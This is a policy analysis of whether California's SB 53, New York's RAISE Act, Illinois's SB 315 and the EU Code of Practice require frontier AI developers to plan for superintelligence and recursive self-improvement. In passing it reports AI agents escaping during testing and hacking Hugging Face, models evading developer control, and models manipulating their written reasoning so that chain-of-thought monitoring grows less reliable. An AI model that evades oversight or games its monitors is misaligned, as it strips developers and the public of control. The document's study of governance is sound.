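# Do laws requiring frontier AI safety frameworks compel planning for superintelligence?

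## The missing superintelligence plans and the laws offered as a remedy

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since written them into law in different ways for the largest developers. Meanwhile, some of those developers have said they are working towards machines more intelligent than people, and critics have complained that none of them has published a credible plan for getting there safely. Whether the new laws require such a plan depends on what a framework must contain.

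### What the developers are aiming at

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists, and the laws do not use the term. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that many AI companies are pursuing it and that opinion on it is split. Some people hope that automated researchers would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly become too capable for anyone to control.

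In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, OpenAI put a date on part of this route, saying it expects to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The post also announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, where an agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The goal for 2028 is a researcher working under human supervision, which falls well short of superintelligence. But in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same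 day, OpenAI's chief scientist writes of a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, with systems that increasingly drive their own development (Pachocki, 2026).

OpenAI admits in its post that it has not yet found a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement with systems that stay aligned.

### The complaint and the defence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety twice a year, has documented the complaint in most detail. Seven researchers and governance experts reviewed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The industry scored lowest on "existential safety", the domain that covers preparation for systems able to match or exceed human capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The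 *AI Safety Index* concludes that the leading companies are advancing quickly towards transformative AI, "yet they lack credible plans to control it". The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three best performers, which scored higher mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. The institute reached a similar conclusion in an edition from the end of 2025, when it said that no company had a robust strategy for controlling systems smarter than humans. Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts judged that no company had produced a testable plan for keeping human control.

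The complaint is about the credibility of the companies' plans and does not imply that they have written nothing. One reviewer called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The grades are also limited evidence. They average expert opinions, not every panellist graded every domain, and the institute relies mostly on public documents. It acknowledges that this makes a poor strategy hard to distinguish from poor disclosure, so a company with a good unpublished plan could score badly. Nor is the institute neutral about building superintelligence, since one of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Still, the companies' own proposals show the gap the institute describes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development,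 but on the institute's reading their proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would lift it or who would decide.

The usual defence is that a detailed plan would be premature, because nobody yet knows enough about the systems it would cover. Pachocki does not put it in those words but supplies the main premises. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. There is no satisfactory theory of how a model will generalise from its training to unfamiliar situations, and Pachocki thinks one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. On this view, it is sensible to build safety cases (structured arguments that a given system is safe enough) iteratively, as the systems become more capable. OpenAI similarly warns that its view of which safeguards are necessary may change as it learns more about the risks.

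Governments face a similar problem. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks.

Recent history gives the defence some support. OpenAI's main method for checking its models has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Pachocki now reports that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning out. A company that had promised two years ago to supervise its future systems this way would now be committed to a method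 that is becoming less reliable.

The same episode also supports planning, because if a safeguard can fail within a few years, a developer has more reason to say in advance what will replace it and what the developer will do if nothing can. Uncertainty rules out a fixed plan, but a developer can still write a conditional one that names the evidence that would call for a different safeguard or a halt. Kahn also points out that Pachocki's position is close to circular, since its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. If only stronger systems can supply the knowledge a plan needs, developers will have the plan only after taking some of the risk it was meant to govern. OpenAI's post gives a month for the automated researcher but no date for the safeguards.

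Pachocki concedes much of the complaint, writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The essay proposes that the law require what companies have not provided on their own, by turning voluntary frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

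### How voluntary frameworks became law

Most frameworks use thresholds: the developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and applies stronger safeguards to a model that reaches a certain level. OpenAI says that in August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then required researchers to run the model in higher-security environments.

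Anthropic published the first well-known frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The deadline applied only to publishing the framework, and no court or regulator could enforce the promise.

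California's first attempt at binding rules, the 2024 bill SB 1047, went further than requiring frameworks. It would have created new liability for harms caused by AI and required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, rebuilt a second bill, SB 53, around that report. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, links to the Seoul text and says SB 53 "codifies" the companies' voluntary commitments. Newsom signed the bill that September. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United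 States and describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of it.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed on December 19, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The resulting amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The third law, Illinois's SB 315, draws heavily on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but is the first to require independent safety audits.

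The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet those duties. If a provider of a model with systemic risk signs the relevant chapter, it commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework.

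The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They define a large frontier developer as a developer of such a model whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that Illinois also places most of its obligations on large frontier developers. Illinois delays the main ones, the framework and audit duties, until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

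| Law | Adopted | In force | Who must have a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Large frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act: 13 June 2024. Code: 10 July 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that have signed the Code's safety chapter; other such providers must show compliance with the Act by other means |
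| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers |

The California and New York legislatures both declared an intent "to create more transparency" with their frontier AI laws. They were not trying to extract plans for superintelligence. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the law's opening findings. In them, California's lawmakers noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding. Both legislatures took a document that companies had designed for themselves and made it compulsory, so any weakness in how that document treats future systems could pass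 into the law.

### Documentation duties and planning duties

A law can require a developer to describe the procedures it uses now (a documentation duty), or to say what safeguards a future system will need and how the developer will have them in place in time (a planning duty). The two are easy to confuse because a company can meet either by publishing something called a framework.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A documentation duty would require the company to explain how it tests its current models for dangerous capabilities, how it monitors the agents its researchers use today, and who reviews the results internally. A planning duty would also require it to explain how it intends to supervise an automated researcher whose written reasoning may no longer reliably reflect its intentions, what work remains before that method is ready, and what happens if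 the method isn't ready by March 2028.

A documentation duty can still bind developers. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but does require a company to follow whatever it has written. A developer that chose to publish a forward-looking plan in its framework would therefore have to follow it for as long as it stayed there. But this may well encourage companies to promise less, so that they have less to breach.

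Threshold rules fall somewhere between the two. A rule such as "If a model can do X, we will apply safeguard Y" looks ahead in that it covers a system that may not exist yet. But it is a plan only if Y is specific and somebody is building it. If Y is still an unsolved research problem, the rule is an intention to solve it by the time a model can do X.

Informed observers do not treat the existing rules as a full answer. The Future of Life Institute says it grades existential-risk strategy partly because leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors, who are much more favourable to SB 53, see its purpose as generating evidence for later policy and list recursive self-improvement among the challenges to which California has yet to respond. Neither judgement settles what the individual clauses require. Four questions can be put to each of them:

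1. **Does the rule make a developer address systems it has not built?** A duty that begins only when a model is ready for release leaves later generations out, however demanding it is about the model at hand.
2. **Must the developer name the safeguards those systems need?** A promise of "appropriate" measures gives an outsider nothing to test.
3. **Must the safeguards exist by a certain date or event?** The event might be the start of a training run, or the point at which AI systems take over most of a company's research. A planning duty with such a deadline is a dated requirement.
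4. **Can anyone reject the plan?** If a regulator can penalise only a missing document, a false statement or a broken promise, a developer can satisfy it with a weak plan that it publishes on time, describes truthfully and follows.

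## Which dangers and which AI models the laws cover

California and New York require a developer's framework to address "catastrophic risks" from its "frontier models". The laws define both terms, and a company may leave out any danger or system that falls outside the definitions, even if it is relevant to superintelligence.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Both states use the same definition, which AGORA reproduces from the California statute. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that something a developer does with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's part may be the model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

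- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A danger has to satisfy every part of this test. If a model defrauded a million people of $2,000 each in separate conversations, the losses would come to $2 billion, but the developer could argue that no single incident came near the minimum. If a criminal directed a model step by step through a cyberattack, the second item would probably not apply, whatever the damage, because a person was supervising the model. The third item is the most relevant to superintelligence. It doesn't require a weapon or a crime, and neither statute defines "evading" control.

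Both laws exclude several risks from their definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can disregard risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, or from harm involving other software if its model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not treat lawful military use of its models as a catastrophic risk, however powerful those models become.

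The exemptions for public information, share values and federal activity were added late, to meet opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the legislature's session ended, lists them among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

A recent escape by AI agents shows how high the laws' thresholds are. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, explain that the agents ran on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, and that OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities internally at the time. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under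 SB 53.

The reporting duty's definition of an incident mostly requires that death, injury or catastrophic harm has already happened. The framework duty concerns risk, so a developer cannot ignore the possibility of a worse escape just because this one hurt nobody. The official's statement also does not settle OpenAI's position under other laws. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General sued the company in November, saying that its lack of safeguards led to the hack.

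### Extinction, gradual loss of influence and concentrated power

Human extinction would far exceed the 50-person threshold, and an AI system that caused it would presumably have evaded someone's control. But the laws impose no extra duty for extinction risks. The definition does not distinguish a risk of 51 deaths from a risk to everyone, and developers may set several tiers of dangerous capability but do not have to. Both legislatures wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this appears in a statement of intent, which creates no separate duty.

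A gradual loss of human influence does not fit the definition well. Governments and companies could hand over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems make better decisions, until people can no longer regain the power to decide. There may be no single incident and no deaths. The systems may never evade control, since somebody authorised each step.

Extreme concentration of power can fall outside the definition even if it happens quickly. A small group could use a superintelligence to dominate a country's economy and politics while the model did exactly what its users wanted. If the group belonged to the federal government and acted lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would also apply. A violent seizure of power might still qualify, for example if the model carried out cyberattacks on its own that killed more than 50 people.

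The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised these dangers. It cited a public statement in which several hundred AI experts called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and quoted a warning that those who control powerful systems "may use them to suppress dissent". The committee's analysis groups the suppression of dissent with other dangers that come from society's widespread reliance on a few companies' models, such as job losses and single points of failure. The statutory definition covers some deliberate misuse and some malfunctions, but has no item for this group of dangers.

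### Whether a distant system's risks are foreseeable

The automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 might help build a far more capable successor. Neither state's law defines "foreseeable", so whether the successor's dangers already count as foreseeable is debatable.

A developer could argue that the laws do not require it to plan for superintelligence. Nobody has designed such a system, and its abilities may depend on discoveries that nobody has made, so the developer might be unable to estimate the chance of harm well enough to call the risk "material". The Assembly analysis gives this argument some support, because it includes loss of human control among the "more speculative risks" and notes that some experts doubt whether AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks is imminent or even attainable. If a court accepted the developer's argument, the framework could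 cover only the company's present models and perhaps the next one.

What lawmakers and companies have written supports the other reading. SB 53's opening findings list loss of control among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The Assembly analysis, though cautious, also describes people asking a sufficiently advanced system to create its own successor. A company that has announced a target month for such a system, and has publicly warned about where it could lead, will struggle to argue that the danger is unforeseeable. The company can foresee that a more capable model might evade control even if it can't predict how the model would do so.

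The second reading seems stronger, particularly since the Hugging Face hack. But it does not create a duty to plan by itself, because the risk must also come from a frontier model, and the definition of that term is backward-looking.

### When a planned system becomes a frontier model

The statutes define a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the 10^26 threshold. Taken literally, that excludes any model whose training is unfinished. But a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much computing power, and a catastrophic risk can arise from a model's "development". Those words would have little effect if the laws ignored every model until its training ended, so the laws can reasonably be read to cover models in training. Their wording gives much less support for covering a model whose training has not begun.

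The way the laws count operations also affects when a model becomes a frontier model. The total includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company makes its automated researcher by further training an existing frontier model, the old total carries over and the new version is a frontier model from the first day, whereas a model trained from scratch becomes one only partway through training, when it passes 10^26 operations.

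The threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the computing power used to run a model, although thousands of copies working together may achieve much more than one.

The revenue test leaves another gap. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework. A start-up that sold nothing could raise billions from investors and train models aimed at superintelligence without having to publish a framework.

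The governor's expert working group had warned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players". The group thought training compute might be the most attractive measure, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The legislature used both compute and revenue thresholds, and late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors still list which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements the law.

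### An automated AI researcher from design to release

Suppose a large frontier developer that operates in both states plans an automated AI researcher, trains it, uses it for its own research and later sells access to it. Different duties begin at each stage.

| Stage | What California and New York require | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing specific to the planned system. The company's framework covers the frontier models it already has. | Nobody outside the company |
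| Training | The framework applies, at the latest once training has used more than 10^26 operations. It must describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft and tampering. | The public sees the framework, with redactions |
| Internal use | The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before using the model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk of the model circumventing oversight. The company also sends the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. | State officials see the summaries in confidence |
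| Release | The company publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. | The public |

During the design stage, the company decides how the researcher will reason, which computers it can reach and how people will supervise it. Some of those decisions may be hard to reverse, yet the company has no duty to describe them. New York comes closest to an early check. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under the act, the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The regulator may ask for more, so it could in principle use the statement to learn about planned systems, but the act does not require it to.

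The later stages also leave a gap for a system that stays inside the company. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they do not count access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer would therefore never have to publish a transparency report on an automated researcher that it used only internally, even if that system were designing its own successor. The public would still have the general framework. An earlier version of California's bill required developers to publish their assessments of internally used models, but the legislature removed that requirement and made summaries of the assessments confidential.

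### The wider European definition

The EU's definition of the danger is much closer to the worry about superintelligence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with severe risks, requires signatories to always consider four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include self-improvement and a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models", which fairly describes recursive self-improvement.

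The chapter sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a slow loss of control can qualify. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it names, using a list of examples that includes concentration of power and risks to democratic processes. A further risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The signatory makes the initial judgement on whether a risk meets these criteria. It would still have to consider whether its models could concentrate power, which a developer in California can leave out of its framework.

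The Code also addresses foreseeability more directly. Its recitals say that signatories should consider extrapolations of current research and development trajectories when they identify risks. A developer that expects its models to automate AI research would find it hard to leave out that trend.

The European duties would begin while the automated researcher was still in development. A signatory's framework must take into account the models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells. The signatory commits to running lighter tests at points it may define by training compute or stage of development, and to continuing a model's development or use only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The full risk assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office are due before the model goes on the market, so a company that kept the automated researcher in-house might never face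 that deadline.

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update it or consider measures based on capability. However, a lower threshold can still cover capable models as training becomes more efficient. The Code has no revenue floor, so a start-up with no sales could have to write a framework if it put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, although smaller companies can comply in simpler ways.

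### Who can change the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 and must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other criteria, whether a company can tell before it starts training a model that the law will apply to it. The department could therefore recommend clearer wording for systems that are still being planned.

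The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department has no mandate to propose adding gradual loss of influence or concentration of power to it. The department also cannot change any definition itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but the legislature replaced that power with the yearly recommendations. New York's review is broader and starts a year later. From January 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must report annually on any updates it recommends to the act, which could include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk.

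## What California and New York require a framework to say

California's law lists ten topics that every framework must cover (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Section 1421 of New York's amended act repeats the list almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Both states define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

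For each topic, the table shows whether the developer must address systems it has not built, whether it must name the safeguards those systems will need, and whether it must have those safeguards ready by a certain date or event. These are three of the questions that distinguish a duty to plan from a duty to document.

| What the framework must describe | Systems not yet built? | Named safeguards? | Date or event for safeguards? |
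|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices | No | No | No |
| Thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Only if the developer sets a threshold above its current models | No | No |
| Mitigations based on the results of testing against those thresholds | Only if such a threshold exists | Partly: the developer describes how it applies mitigations, but need not assign one to each threshold | No |
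| Review of risks and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house | No: the review begins when a model reaches that decision | No | Partly: the decision triggers a review, but the developer need not find the safeguards adequate |
| Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | No | No | No |
| Updates to the framework, including any criteria that trigger them | Only if the developer chooses a trigger that looks ahead | No | No |
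| Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | No: unreleased models only | Current security practices | No |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | No | No | No |
| Internal governance to make sure the developer carries all this out | No | No | No |
| Risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | No: models already in use, released or not | Partly: the developer describes how it manages the risk, by whatever means it chooses | No |

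No column has a plain "yes" for any topic. How much the "partly" and "only if" entries count depends first on a few words that introduce the list.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck suggests that the different verbs may make no practical difference, though "handles" may hint at a greater expectation that the developer has put its processes into operation.

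The words "in detail", which Gluck does not discuss, probably matter more. In July 2025, a draft of SB 53 similarly required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The phrase was gone by September, and three business groups thanked the bill's author for changing the level of detail required. The groups evidently expected the phrase to burden their members. New York's regulator therefore has better grounds than California's to object to a sentence such as "We apply mitigations appropriate to the risk." But a developer can meet New York's standard with a very detailed account of what it does today.

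Neither state prescribes a threshold, a test or a safeguard. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" seems too generous to developers, since the enacted text has only "how", and a document admitting that a company assesses nothing would hardly count as a protocol to "manage, assess, and mitigate" risk. A developer therefore needs some process, but it might still be able to write that its approach to third-party assessment is not to use any.

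### The topics that look furthest ahead

Capability thresholds are inherently forward-looking, since a developer sets them largely to detect when a new model becomes more dangerous than the last. But the developer decides what each threshold measures, how high to set it and how many to have, so it may set its highest threshold at whatever level of capability it likes.

A company could cover each kind of harm in the definition of catastrophic risk by setting one threshold for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, another for models that could attack a well-defended power grid, and a third for models that could switch off the company's monitoring software. Neither law requires it to add a threshold for a model that can run a research programme without supervision, or for anything such a model might design.

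Any gap in the thresholds also leaves a gap in the mitigations, because the developer only has to describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of its threshold assessments. The wording also puts testing before mitigation, so a developer could write that it will work out further safeguards before releasing any model that crosses its highest threshold. Those safeguards need not exist when the developer publishes its framework, and nobody has to be working on them.

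Of the items in the list, the review before release or extensive internal use is the closest to a deadline, because it is tied to an event. The developer must describe how it considers the "adequacy of mitigations" at that point, but the laws don't forbid it to go ahead if it finds them inadequate. Only the developer's own framework can forbid this, and the developer can leave that prohibition out. The laws also don't define "extensively", so the developer has some freedom to decide when internal use requires a review.

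Update triggers could do more for planning than any other topic. A company could commit to rewriting its framework before AI systems take over most of its research, which would force it to reconsider its safeguards when recursive self-improvement becomes a practical concern. But a company only has to describe "any criteria that trigger updates", so it can comply without having any. It must still review the framework every year and update it "as appropriate".

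Internal use is the topic closest to the worry about superintelligence, since a company might never release an automated AI researcher. A developer can omit a higher threshold from its framework, but it must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI, for instance, has to describe how it manages the risk that its research agents evade monitoring. If it relies on reading the agents' written reasoning, and that method is becoming less reliable, the description would have to reflect that, because both laws prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But OpenAI would not have to identify a replacement method, or say what it would do if it found none.

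### Reports on individual models

The framework describes a developer's general procedures. Two other documents record what happened when the developer applied them to particular models.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model. The developer decides in its framework how much it can change a model before it must publish a new report.

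A developer may publish the report on the day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision and the limitations of the assessments behind it. The enacted law requires none of this. Such an explanation would have given outsiders some idea of what risks the company might accept next time, although a report on a finished model could not have served as a plan for later ones.

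Large frontier developers must send state officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, usually every three months. In California, a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the new office that administers the act must agree to any different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider seeking an agreement to report less often.

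The Assembly committee defended the summaries, arguing that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, when no transparency report exists. The business groups replied that reporting every three months was unnecessary and that hackers or foreign adversaries might obtain the information. Both states keep the summaries confidential, although New York's office may pass them to other government bodies.

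A sequence of summaries could show officials how a company's internal risks were changing as AI systems took over more of its research, which would help in judging how close recursive self-improvement was. But developers only have to summarise assessments they have made, and neither law specifies how often they must make them. The summaries also don't have to cover the next system a company intends to build.

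### What a developer may black out

Developers may redact their published frameworks and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

Under these exceptions, even a company that had written a good plan for superintelligence might lawfully publish it without its most informative parts. A plan for supervising a future automated researcher would probably disclose the company's research direction, which is a trade secret, and the weaknesses it expected in its own controls, which an attacker could use. A description of today's testing procedure, by comparison, may reveal little that competitors do not already know.

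The business groups wanted still more protection, arguing that requiring companies to justify redactions was less effective than never requiring them to disclose the sensitive information. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the public see a redacted protocol and the Attorney General see the full text on request. The original RAISE bill would have given New York officials nearly the same access. The redaction provisions now in force in California, and due to take effect in New York, require the developer to keep the full text but do not give officials a right to inspect it. An Attorney General who sued a developer could probably obtain it through the courts.

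### The safety duties that lawmakers took out

SB 1047 shows that California's legislature could write a forward-looking rule. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to put a written safety and security protocol into effect "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. The protocol's protections, if they worked as intended, would have had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, and other harms of similar gravity.

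The bill also required a developer's protocol to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that the model could create another powerful model in a dangerous way, and to describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to have the means to shut it down in place before training started. Each year, it had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

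These duties would have come close to setting a deadline for planning for an automated AI researcher. The developer would have had to plan for the model's role in building successors before starting to train it. SB 1047 would also have prohibited any use of a model beyond its own training and evaluation, even within the company, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the bill required planning only one model ahead, so a company that planned to start training its automated researcher in 2028 would have had no duty to produce a protocol for it in 2026.

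Supporters thought these demands were modest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called risk assessments, combined with a prohibition in extreme cases, "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*.

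The governor vetoed the bill for different reasons. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions, and did not consider whether they were used in high-risk settings. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe and called for "proactive guardrails", but wanted them to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

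These objections are not arguments against planning. Analyzing AI's trajectory is itself a way of looking ahead, and SB 53 does not require developers to do it. SB 53 also uses a computing threshold of the same size as SB 1047's, so the complaint about focusing on large models applies to both. The desire to avoid telling companies how to build their systems explains the change better. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

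Anthropic also argued that without compulsory disclosure, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. A law that makes every large developer publish and follow a framework might limit that pressure. According to an analysis by the Senate Rules Committee, the bill's sponsors told legislators that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". These arguments support a law that preserves current practice, but they give no reason to expect that the law would produce the superintelligence plans that current practice lacks.

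Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 further as it moved through the legislature. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. Disclosure was far weaker than SB 1047's requirement to have that ability, but the ten topics in the enacted law do not include this disclosure.

New York's legislature initially went further than California's final law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer's protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" that risk if they worked. Its testing procedure had to examine whether the model could evade control or be used to create another frontier model in a way that made critical harm more likely. These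 duties took effect before deployment, later than those in SB 1047, which took effect at the start of training. But the bill defined deployment to include a developer's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it, so it might have covered an automated researcher working on a successor inside the company.

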